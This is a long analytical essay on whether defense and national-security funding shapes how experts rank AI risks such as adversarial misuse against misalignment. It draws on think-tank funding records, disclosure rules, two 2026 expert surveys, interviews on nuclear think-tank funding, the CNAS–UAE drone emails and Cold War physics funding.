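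Most defense money on campus pays for engineering and science. Some universities run a university-affiliated research center, a laboratory with a long-term contract to maintain technical skills the Pentagon needs. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins is one. In 2023 Howard University won a five-year, $90 million contract to lead such a center on autonomous military systems. That averages $18 million a year, more than CNAS's yearly revenue and more than twice what contractors gave to all 75 think tanks in 2024.

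The Howard contract pays engineers to make autonomous systems work, not to study whether China is a greater danger than misalignment. Technical funding could still affect the policy debate indirectly, since the engineers may form opinions on that question and some will advise the government. But counting the $90 million as funding for AI policy research would make national-security money look far more important to that research than the records support.

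The National Science Foundation's yearly survey of university research spending sorts federal money by agency and academic field, so it can show how much the Defense Department spends on computer science at a given university. But AI policy isn't one of its fields, and a policy center may be part of a school of government, a law school or an engineering department. Intelligence agencies also classify some of their contracts. A researcher who wanted to estimate how much defense money pays for university work on AI policy would have to ask each center about each project.

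### Finding the money for AI risk work

The same problem arises at think tanks. CSIS's *Our Donors* lists everyone who gave $5,000 or more in fiscal 2025, without separating project funding, unrestricted support and endowment gifts. Readers can't tell whether a contractor on the list paid for a study of AI, a study of missile defense or building maintenance. CSIS's center for AI is named after the technology entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, and the think tank's tax form lists the director's salary, but neither the name nor the salary shows what share of the center's budget comes from contractors.

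Foundations often publish more detail. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* describes the foundation's two-year grant to that think tank in June 2024 "for a project on U.S.-China competition in emerging technologies". The project covers quantum technology and AI, and ways to limit the effects of technological breakthroughs by "peer competitors", above all China. The grant also pays for unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on the military uses of AI, including work on a shared glossary.

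This grant complicates the critics' account in two ways. First, the language of competition appears in work that a private foundation chose to support, so a researcher who found the same language in a CNAS paper couldn't attribute it to CNAS's contractor donors without checking who paid for that paper. Second, a grant for a project with "competition" in its title can fund diplomacy between the competitors, which anyone who classified the grant by title alone would miss.

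### Disclosure rules

American think tanks must report how much of their money came from contributions, investments and other broad sources on a yearly tax form, the Form 990, but they don't have to make their donors' names public. Some do so voluntarily. Responsible Statecraft cites a survey by On Think Tanks in which 35 percent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 58 percent in Africa and 67 percent in Asia.

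The House of Representatives, unlike the Senate, requires witnesses to complete a "Truth in Testimony" form about possible conflicts of interest, though Freeman and Cleveland-Stout say that many ignore it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute did disclose funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics when he testified in 2023 about Replicator, a Pentagon program to build swarms of autonomous drones. All three companies had a stake in the subject.

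Even in the House, the form can't make up for an employer that keeps its donors secret. Between 2021 and 2024, 34 percent of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organizations that disclosed no donors. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout also say that 79 percent of the witnesses came from think tanks that take contractor money. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so either the 79 percent covers only witnesses from think tanks that disclose donors, or Quincy learned about some undisclosed donors in other ways. The 34 percent figure is safer to quote.

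Most attempts to tighten the rules have concerned foreign money. In 2020 the State Department asked think tanks that wanted to work with it to disclose foreign government funding on their websites. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023. The proposed Think Tank Transparency Act would require think tanks to disclose foreign government donors. It had not become law when Responsible Statecraft reported the 2024 figures and urged Congress to pass it.

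The act would do little to settle the argument over national-security funding, because it doesn't cover American contractors or the Pentagon. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout propose a broader law requiring nonprofits that try to influence policy to name every corporate, US government and foreign government donor that gives more than $10,000. That would identify any contractors that fund the 30 silent think tanks. It wouldn't show which experts or projects the money paid for unless Congress also required think tanks to report what each donation was for.

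## Surveys: how security practitioners and AI experts rank the risks

Surveys record what experts believe, which funding records don't show, but they seldom record who pays the respondents. Two surveys from 2026 bear most directly on the dispute, one of American national-security practitioners and one of an international panel of AI specialists. They can show whether security practitioners hold the views that critics attribute to them, but not whether funding changes anyone's ranking, because neither survey's main results compare people who receive national-security funding with people who don't.

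### Who answered the IST survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey and received 111 complete responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They started with their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each participant $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online, which may have made them more guarded.

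Eighty-seven percent of respondents work or have worked for the government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47 percent have served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The group includes retired generals and former under secretaries. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at the launch that her organization had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

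The respondents aren't typical security officials. More than 93 percent have worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent deal with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. More of them named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise (55 percent) than defense and weapons (35 percent). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and who care about the risks IST works on. Officers who regard AI as ordinary software had little reason to spend 50 minutes on the questions. The respondents are therefore probably more worried about AI in general than the wider security community is. It is harder to guess whether this also affects how they rank the risks.

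### Adversaries come first, on one question

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent included adversarial misuse, and 51 percent included automated disinformation and narrative manipulation. Thirty-nine percent chose cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, and the same share chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST's press release for the survey, adds that only 6 percent chose AI's ability to infer sensitive information from open sources, although 87 percent believed AI could do it.

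These five figures add up to 207 percentage points. Each respondent could name three threats, so the total for all options can't exceed 300, which leaves at most 93 points for any other options. Each of those was below 39 percent, including misalignment and domestic harms such as job loss, if the list had separate entries for them.

So far the results match what critics would predict, but the question favored that outcome. It was about threats to national security, and an enemy attack fits that description better than a wrongful arrest or a lost job. The winning option was also broad, covering terrorists as well as states. Every respondent saw the options in the same order, and people sometimes favor options near the top of a list.

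Respondents ranked the risks differently on other questions in the same survey. When IST asked about bringing AI into the military, they worried most that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them, and 62 percent put this among their top three concerns. Weapons that kill without human authorization came second, and the erosion of American technological superiority by adversaries' AI came third.

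The 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons were also more worried about mistakes than about attacks. Sixty-two percent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose the tendency to trust a machine's advice under time pressure. In their written answers, they most feared accidental nuclear war caused by an AI error, a misreading or false data. On diplomacy, respondents were most concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI.

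The same group thus put adversaries first when they considered threats to the country, but lower when they considered the country's own use of AI. Because an expert's ranking can depend on the question, a researcher testing the critics' claim could find that funding affects the answers to one question but not another.

The survey provides less evidence about domestic harms. IST asked which "red lines", or prohibitions, respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Ninety-six percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 56 percent wanted to prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent, the lowest share, wanted to prohibit mass surveillance. Asking about escalation makes surveillance look less relevant, because spying on one's own citizens rarely leads to war. The low ranking therefore doesn't necessarily show that security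 practitioners care less about harms at home, though critics could read it that way. A majority also supported the surveillance prohibition, even though most respondents had worked for the government it would restrain.

### How likely is loss of control?

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. These answers suggest that most of the security practitioners surveyed do not dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

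IST's own publicity misreports this result. According to the press release, 33 percent of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", and the survey's web page repeats the mistake. The 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave for AI escaping control, not the share who expect it. Half of them gave that probability or a lower one, and half gave that probability or a higher one. In the full report, the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so about a quarter of respondents gave 75 percent or more. The share who think loss of control more likely than not must therefore be between about a quarter and a half.

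According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch and said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Some were, but the median estimate was one in three, which is too low to describe respondents in general as confident.

The answers clustered at both ends of the range, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. Respondents may disagree about the facts, or they may have had different events in mind. Someone who thinks of managers slowly handing decisions to software could reasonably give 75 percent, while someone who imagines a system that nobody can ever shut down could give 15 percent. The press release describes a scenario in which humans have no way to regain control, which is closer to the system that nobody can shut down.

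Many respondents evidently don't equate loss of control with mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people, even though the time frame for that question ran to 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent.

An expert can give loss of control a high probability and still put adversaries first. For example, she might give it a one-in-three chance but rank misuse higher because she regards misuse as almost certain. The critics' claim is about how experts rank the risks, and the IST results don't rule out that funding affects the ranking. The results do contradict the cruder criticism that security experts think about China and ignore the technology itself.

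IST's account of the written answers is less consistent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list as a point of consensus that most respondents thought the security community neglects misalignment and the erosion of human oversight, but their detailed findings attribute this concern to "a smaller but insistent group". The detailed findings are safer to rely on. The team used language models to help find themes in more than 1,000 open answers, then read the answers to check the results.

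### How much risk is AI leadership worth?

One question came close to measuring support for the competition framing. IST asked what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Anyone who thinks losing to China would be the worst outcome should be willing to accept a fairly high level. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, while 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent of all respondents who would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

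The survey's most quoted result combines this question with the estimates of catastrophe by 2050. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. Forty-five percent placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16 percent placed the two in the same range. The 61 percent represents only about 34 people, or 31 percent of the whole sample.

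Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report these numbers correctly in their detailed findings, but elsewhere they write that most experts believe the risk exceeds their own threshold, when the figure is 45 percent. The press release opens by referring to "a majority of national security experts" and doesn't mention that half the sample is missing. The missing half could differ from the rest in either direction, because a person may decline to give a number if the danger seems far-fetched or impossible to measure.

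Respondents were also divided over whether to prioritize speed or safety. Thirty-eight percent preferred a balance, 32 percent favored safety (12 percent strongly), and 29 percent favored speed (2 percent strongly).

A few months earlier, Secretary Hegseth had taken a firmer position in a Pentagon memorandum that put speed ahead of alignment and treated some testing rules as obstacles. The IST respondents rated testing as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, with 74 percent giving it one of the top two scores. Only 10 percent wanted the country to prioritize AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, and 10 percent opposed American efforts to reach arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

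The survey is weak evidence that government ties don't influence people's priorities. If working for the government were enough to make people adopt the Pentagon's priorities, more respondents should have chosen speed. But many of them have left government, and the memorandum was only months old when they answered. IST also kept their answers confidential, so a think-tank analyst could tell IST that safety matters more and still leave that opinion out of a report for a Pentagon sponsor.

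### A sponsor on the other side

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* describes the Future of Life Institute as both a partner in the survey and its supporter. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it had a reason to prefer results that showed alarm about loss of control.

A sponsor can affect which questions a retired general answers more easily than it can change what he thinks. The project set out to record how likely security professionals thought it was that humans would lose control of AI. Respondents gave numerical estimates for loss of control, catastrophe and extinction. The published findings include no such estimate for an AI attack by China or another adversary, so the survey's most striking probabilities all concern the dangers that the Future of Life Institute emphasizes.

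The press release has a similar tilt. Its title comes from one respondent's prediction that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. Its first sentence reports the finding on tolerance for catastrophe, which is based on answers from 56 people, and the 72 percent figure for adversarial misuse comes later.

None of this shows that the sponsor interfered, and IST may have chosen the same emphasis by itself. The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, had no obvious reason to want adversarial misuse ranked first, so that result is hard to attribute to its influence. The figures on control and catastrophe suit the institute better and deserve more caution. However, the institute also works on misuse, so this distinction is imperfect. At the launch, its representative, Hamza Chaudhry, called for better cyber defenses for water and power utilities and for detailed talks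 with China.

Respondents were suspicious of AI companies' outside influence. Many wrote that the government lacks the expertise to check what vendors tell it. One warned that companies could "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive made this worry a main point of its report on the survey. These complaints don't measure companies' influence, but they are consistent with the view that defense money is not the most important influence on AI policy.

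### A panel of AI specialists

Testing whether only security practitioners rank the risks this way requires a group with other backgrounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, corporate risk managers, national policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

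The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and reasons between rounds. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks on which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who thought a risk would probably cause substantial harm but might be catastrophic could put 70 points on the middle level, 10 on the highest, and the rest on the other levels.

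Five risks came out as the most severe if governments and companies take no new measures:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart, so their order means little. The chances of catastrophe are also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent for competitive dynamics. Misalignment isn't in the table, yet the panel gave it about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than competitive dynamics and clearly more than false information. How worried experts appear to be about misalignment therefore depends on which of the two measures a writer cites.

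Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as competition by AI developers or "state-like actors" that raises the risk of releasing unsafe and error-prone systems. An expert who ranked this risk high was therefore warning about the race itself, not endorsing the view that America must beat China. The panel thought this risk responds well to policy. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points to 7 percent, a drop of more than half. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 points to 12 percent.

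In a separate question similar to IST's, all the experts, whatever their specialty, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent each). If the experts had picked at random from the 24 risks, an average of 12.5 percent would have chosen each one.

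Both groups therefore put the harmful use of AI at or near the top, and both worry a lot about disinformation. Most of the Delphi panel doesn't appear to work in national security, so experts probably don't need Pentagon money to reach this ranking. The public also worries about adversaries. In a Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. The poll is only a rough baseline, because Gallup didn't ask how such attacks compared with other dangers.

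The clearest difference is over power centralization, the concentration of wealth and influence among those who control AI. The Delphi panel ranked it second among its concerns, but it isn't among the top four threats in the IST survey. Critics would expect this gap because concentrated power is partly a domestic harm. The wording of the IST question could also explain the gap, since few people would call a company's market power a threat to national security.

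### Why the percentages don't line up

It would be a mistake to subtract one survey's percentages from the other's and call the result an effect of working in security. The two teams asked different people different questions:

| | IST survey | Delphi study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 111 US-based security practitioners and experts | 272 AI experts in 37 countries |
| Dates | April to July 2026 | September to November 2025 |
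| Subject | Threats to US national security | 24 risks to society in general |
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | More than 10 million deaths | For example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses |
| Deadline for catastrophe | 2050 | 2030 |
| Saw other people's answers | No | Yes, between rounds |
| Supporter | Future of Life Institute | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |

The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only about a quarter of the IST respondents gave AI as a whole at least a 10 percent chance of causing one by 2050. The two studies define catastrophe differently, so this gap may overstate how much more alarmed AI specialists are than security practitioners. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the IST survey.

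The dates of the two surveys also affect how their results compare. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, appeared after the Delphi study ended and shortly before the IST survey opened. IST stopped collecting answers before the public learned of the summer's AI security incidents, which might have raised concern about control.

Even within the Delphi study, the ranking depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th when experts named their three main concerns, but 20th when they estimated severity. Part of the reason is that everyone answered the first question, while only self-declared specialists rated each risk's severity, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. If a change of question can move a risk twelve places within one panel, a difference of a few places between two panels is weak evidence that their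 members' funding affected the rankings.

The format of a question can also affect the answers. In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers gave privacy far more weight when they chose from a list than when they answered in their own words. IST gave respondents a list of threats, and its open questions covered other topics, such as gaps in the security community's understanding of AI, so it is unclear how many of the 72 percent would have mentioned adversarial misuse unprompted.

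### Employers and funders

Comparing people within one survey by where they work, as O'Donovan and colleagues did for universities, companies and the public sector, would not reliably get around these problems. A person's employer is a poor guide to who funds their work. A university computer scientist may depend on a Defense Department grant, and a civil servant in the health department has no connection with the military.

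The Delphi study has the same limitation. Its co-authors, many of whom also served as panelists, include people from RAND, the Center for a New American Security and IST. At RAND, for instance, either the Pentagon or a foundation may pay for an expert's time. Many other co-authors call themselves independent, but an independent consultant can have a defense contractor as a client. The paper's results by sector cover the parts of the economy AI might harm, not where the experts work. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, but grouping it by employer would still not show who funds each expert's work.

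The two surveys also overlap. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, is the Delphi study's IST co-author. One person would hardly affect the results, but other people may have answered both surveys, and this is hard to check because the answers are anonymous.

The background questions that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe covered expertise, government service and experience with AI, but not funding. Government service can't stand in for funding, because a salaried official doesn't depend on the next grant as a think-tank analyst might, and some officials are closer to being the funder. The comparison would also be between about 97 people who have worked for the government and 14 who haven't. With groups of that size, a gap of up to about 25 percentage points in the share who chose adversarial misuse could easily be due to chance.

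The press release invites researchers to propose further analysis of the IST data. They could check whether people who served in the Defense Department rank adversaries higher than former diplomats do, but many people would belong to both groups. The shares for the departments add up to 196 percent, so the average respondent with government experience has served in about two of them. It would be more useful to add a question to the next survey about what share of respondents' pay over the past three years came from defense or intelligence agencies, contractors, AI companies and foundations, with answers in broad ranges to protect anonymity. The answers would not separate influence from selection, but they would let researchers measure the gap that both sides are trying to explain.

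## Interviews and correspondence: what experts and donors say about influence

Analysts and donors can describe things that surveys and funding records miss, such as a canceled project or a report that nobody dared to propose. The study closest to the critics' claim, *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), concerns nuclear weapons. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris looked up who funds 45 leading think tanks and interviewed people who give and receive the money.

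### How the nuclear study worked

Egeland and Pelopidas wanted to test an argument by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions get money and political support if they back the existing nuclear order and lose out if they don't. Egeland and Pelopidas outline their method in a summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They took the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security and checked which funders each one acknowledged. They counted a funder as having a stake in nuclear weapons if it was a company that makes them or a government that explicitly bases its security on nuclear deterrence. All 45 think tanks had taken money from at least one such funder. Money from groups that want to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison.

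This definition covers much more than defense money. Two British think tanks, Chatham House and the Royal United Services Institute, receive substantial sums from Britain's foreign ministry and the US State Department. Both governments rely on nuclear deterrence, so a grant from either ministry would seem to count even if it paid for research on trade. The result doesn't show that all 45 took money from a defense department or a weapons maker. Most of the think tanks don't disclose exact amounts, so one that got 1 percent of its budget from these funders counts the same as one that got half.

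The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers worked from prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. They spoke to current and former think-tank analysts and to donors' grant managers. At the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel on think-tank funding, Pelopidas said that people had talked because he and Egeland promised not to name them. Anonymity probably made the accounts franker, but it also prevents anyone else from checking them.

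### What the analysts described

Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* reports that funders rarely censored work outright, but one analyst lost an entire project after a major funder intervened. Another had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt when a government abruptly withdrew its money. The think tank had published a lot of critical work on deterrence, and he was certain that the government's reasons were political, though the government might give a different account.

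An analyst at a third think tank recalled that pressure from a funder had steered a report away from critical analysis. Staff were to avoid "government militarism" and write about "what the terrorists are doing instead". Although it is one person's memory of one report, this account is the closest in the interviews to what critics say about AI, because the funder wanted less attention on a government's own conduct and more on its enemies.

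Self-censorship was much more common. Egeland and Pelopidas write that most of the analysts admitted to it (Responsible Statecraft says "nearly all") and that all of them thought it a serious problem for the field. Some analysts softened their language or conclusions, and more of them avoided certain topics. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. Sinclair's *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo* quotes one who would "of course never propose" anything that conflicted with a funder's interests or worldview. Another felt largely free, but within "certain boundaries" on subjects such as deterrence.

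Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the most influence when they decide whom to pay. "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse," one interviewee told them. They call part of this process "perspective filtering," in which think tanks know what their funders expect and hire people who already agree.

At the Quincy panel, Pelopidas used perspective filtering to answer the common objection that think-tank analysts sincerely believe what they write. He accepted that they do, but argued that the money still matters if it determines which sincere people get hired. This is a selection effect, so it doesn't support the claim that funding changes how an expert ranks risks. Self-censorship is better evidence for that claim, at least for published work.

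### What the donors said they were buying

Some donors wanted access to the informal circles where officials discuss policy, and some wanted a better reputation. Others hoped to promote a particular policy, or to make think tanks dependent enough to censor themselves. A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapons said of grant recipients, "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce." The manager said the grants improved the company's "brand", and hoped recipients would think twice before saying anything that might harm it.

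According to Sinclair, a former grant manager at the defense ministry of a nuclear-armed country said that funding potential critics "is a good option" for anyone who doesn't want a debate. At the panel, Pelopidas presented the two remarks as if one person had made both, so it is unclear whether they are evidence about one donor or two.

These admissions deserve more weight than the same accusations from a critic, because the grant managers had little to gain by making them. But they show what the donors wanted without showing whether they got it. They also don't fully match the critics' claim about AI. A company that doesn't care about the research wants its grantees not to criticize the company, and has no obvious reason to care whether they rank China above misalignment. An AI contractor with the same attitude would mostly discourage work on how its own products fail or enable surveillance.

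### What the interviews can establish

Because all 45 think tanks took the money, Egeland and Pelopidas had no unfunded group for comparison and can't show that analysts without such funding discuss disarmament more freely. The next best test would compare think tanks that depend heavily on these funders with those that hardly need them. Egeland and Pelopidas agree that the size of a donation and the length of a contract probably matter, but they lacked the figures to test this.

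Pelopidas said at the panel that the United States and Russia dismantled about 80 percent of their nuclear arsenals between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, yet nearly all of today's leading think tanks recommend only small adjustments. Deep cuts are evidently possible, and funding could explain why experts rarely propose them. But the earlier cuts came as the Cold War ended, and an analyst writing during Russia's war in Ukraine might think new ones unwise whoever pays her. She might also want to be useful to officials who have already ruled them out.

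Some of the testimony doesn't need a comparison group. If a funder steps in and a project ends, the funder's part in that case is fairly clear. But we can't tell from the interviews how often this happens, or how different the field would look without it.

Analysts may also misjudge their own motives. Someone who dropped a proposal on disarmament may blame the funder when her director would have rejected it anyway. Another analyst may feel completely free after spending years on questions chosen by a sponsor. A similar study of nuclear funding, published by Responsible Statecraft in 2021, gave unconscious bias as one reason it could not establish how the money had affected think tanks' work.

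Egeland and Pelopidas draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they say their concern is the makeup of the field as a whole. They don't claim that all funded experts do poor or biased work. They rely on much of that work themselves, and they accept that close ties to a government or company can sometimes help an analyst. In the journal article, however, they urge readers to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations rather than research organizations. The interviews support the milder conclusion about the field much better.

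Published criticism of the study is hard to find. Responsible Statecraft and the Morning Star, the left-wing British newspaper that ran Sinclair's article, already distrusted the think tanks, and Sinclair noted that the mainstream media had ignored the research. Its authors avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, since their research program refuses money from both the nuclear weapons business and antinuclear campaigners, and the European Research Council paid for the project.

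Pressure from defense funders may be weaker in AI policy than in nuclear policy. The main dispute over nuclear weapons is whether to keep the weapons that the funders produce. A dispute over whether China or misalignment is the greater danger doesn't threaten the Pentagon in the same way, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to want AI systems that follow orders. Nuclear analysts who offend their sponsors also have few other sources of funding, since abolitionists have so little money. AI analysts can apply to foundations that worry about loss of control, such as Coefficient Giving, although an analyst who depends on a foundation could censor herself to avoid offending it.

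### The drone-export correspondence

Emails written at the time don't depend on anyone's memory. In 2017 hackers gave journalists messages from an account that Yousef al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington, used for official business. The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) reported that some of the messages concerned a study by the think tank CNAS.

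The Emirates wanted to buy American military drones, but the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, restricts exports of missiles and some large drones. On June 24, 2016, Michele Flournoy, the chief executive of CNAS and a former senior Pentagon official, sent Otaiba a proposal to study the costs and benefits of the Emirates joining the agreement, and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". The following month CNAS invoiced the embassy for $250,000. Flournoy was then widely expected to become secretary of defense if Hillary Clinton won the election, so the embassy had reasons to want a good relationship with her whatever the study concluded.

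CNAS sent Otaiba the private study in February 2017, and he passed it to senior Emirati officials. In May he thanked Flournoy and a colleague, writing that the study would "help push the debate in the right direction" and might support drone manufacturers who wanted a similar conclusion. In June CNAS published a separate report that recommended looser limits on drone exports (CNAS, 2017). It proposed selling armed drones to close partners and allies that agreed to principles for their proper use, and argued that American reluctance to sell was driving customers, including the Emirates, to China. This warning about competition with China suited the Emirates, which wanted to buy American weapons.

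CNAS confirmed the payment. Its spokesman, Neal Urwitz, said that both papers expressed the scholars' own views and that the money had also supported a drone project already under way. He added that CNAS disclosed its Emirati funding on its website and in testimony to Congress.

The emails show that a donor helped to choose the question and was pleased with the answer. In the emails that The Intercept quotes, Otaiba never asks for a particular conclusion. The Intercept doesn't report whether the authors already favored looser export rules before the summer of 2016. If they did, the embassy paid people who agreed with it. The hackers also chose what to release, so the messages may not be typical of how CNAS deals with donors.

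Pelopidas argues that a funder's interest in the outcome biases research, and that it matters little whether the funder is public or private, foreign or domestic. The Emirati embassy, though not an American defense contractor, had as clear an interest in drone exports as any manufacturer. But the Pentagon can offer an American analyst things that an embassy can't, including a security clearance and her next job, so the case may be weak evidence of how Pentagon funding affects research.

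In February 2014 CSIS published a report in favor of expanding drone exports. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in a Common Dreams opinion piece (2016), one closed-door meeting had "Political obstacles to export" on its agenda, and the invitation lists included a lobbyist for General Atomics, which makes drones. CSIS also invited Boeing and Lockheed Martin, both major donors. John Hamre, the head of CSIS, replied that General Atomics' money in 2013 was "not project-based support". CorpWatch's *General Atomics Funded U.S. Think Tank That Promoted Increased Drone Exports* calls this backtracking from a thank-you note in the report.

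Even if Hamre is right, the contractors had access to the people writing the report, and unrestricted donations can buy that access as easily as project grants can. The two think tanks also reached similar conclusions, although one had donors that sold drones and the other had donors that bought them. Both sets of donors may have influenced the conclusions, or many security experts may have favored drone exports anyway.

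### What think tanks say in their defense

Think tanks usually respond to such reports by citing their rules. CNAS claims "sole editorial direction and control" over its work and takes no institutional positions, so each publication represents only its authors. The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires donors to agree that the council keeps control of content and conclusions. Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* forbid staff from letting outsiders influence scholars' recommendations.

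These rules are useful because they give an analyst something to cite when a donor complains about a draft. But they mostly guard against direct interference, which Egeland and Pelopidas found to be rare. An analyst can avoid proposing projects that donors might dislike, and a director can hire people donors will like, without breaking any rule. CNAS says its drone papers complied with its policy, which may well be true, since a donor can help choose a paper's question and still leave the authors full control over what they conclude.

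Donors can benefit from a think tank's titles as well as its recommendations. In an investigation published with The New York Times, WGBH (2016) reported that Brookings made an executive at the property developer Lennar a senior fellow, and that he used the title to promote the company's San Francisco project. An internal memo had recommended him as "a trusted adviser" while Brookings was seeking $100,000 from Lennar. A rule that protects scholars' recommendations would not prevent this.

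The Institute for Security and Technology goes further in its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, which says that the institute accepts money only from donors who do not seek to influence its research. But it is hard to know which donors meet that condition. The grant manager who hoped that recipients would think twice, for example, presumably did not say so in the award letter.

Think tanks can also point to their many donors, and CNAS publishes a long list of its own. Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks told the Quincy panel that a diverse funding base reduces any one donor's influence. This helps most when the donors want different things, but ten contractors that sell to the Pentagon all share an interest in a large defense budget.

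Donors also consider who else supports an applicant. Michael Hartmann, who worked for almost 20 years at the Bradley Foundation, a conservative funder in Milwaukee, told the same panel that its staff looked at applicants' lists of other supporters. A familiar name gave them "comfort" in recommending a grant, while a surprising one could prompt more questions. If other funders do the same, a think tank's early donors may affect who gives later, and a long list of donors will be less varied than it looks.

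### Testimony from AI policy researchers

Few people who work on AI policy have given first-hand accounts of pressure from funders, and few have described in detail working without it. Think tanks issue general assurances, but there seems to be no interview study of AI experts comparable to the nuclear one.

AI experts' silence about funding pressure is weak evidence that the pressure doesn't exist. According to Pelopidas, nobody had studied how funding affects nuclear policy analysis before he and Egeland did, and the field had assumed that its money caused no problems. Analysts then described self-censorship to researchers who asked about it and promised to protect their identities. AI experts may have similar stories, or they may not have been pressured.

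A study of AI policy could improve on the nuclear study by interviewing people funded by the Pentagon, companies or foundations, as well as people with no such funding. Asking about specific decisions, such as why an analyst abandoned their last proposal, would help because these are easier to check against drafts and emails than a general feeling of pressure. Interviewers should also ask for cases in which an analyst published something a sponsor disliked and kept the grant, so that the study doesn't collect only complaints.

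## Before and after: what happened when military money arrived or left

An analyst who describes her own self-censorship may misremember it or misjudge her motives. Historians can instead compare what a field studied before military money arrived with what it studied afterward, using budgets, papers and letters from the time. They have done this most thoroughly for American physics and oceanography during the Cold War. Physicists and oceanographers don't rank threats, so their history is evidence about AI policy only by analogy. But it shows what a dominant funder can change, and why historians still disagree about how much military money changed these fields.

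### Cold War physics

The historian Paul Forman made the case against military funding in a 1987 article. Kaiser (2020), who teaches the history of physics at MIT, went through Forman's figures in a lecture. American funding for basic physics, meaning research not tied to a particular device, grew 25-fold from the eve of the Second World War to the early 1950s. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of that funding in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. The military share rose even though the United States had created a civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation, in 1950.

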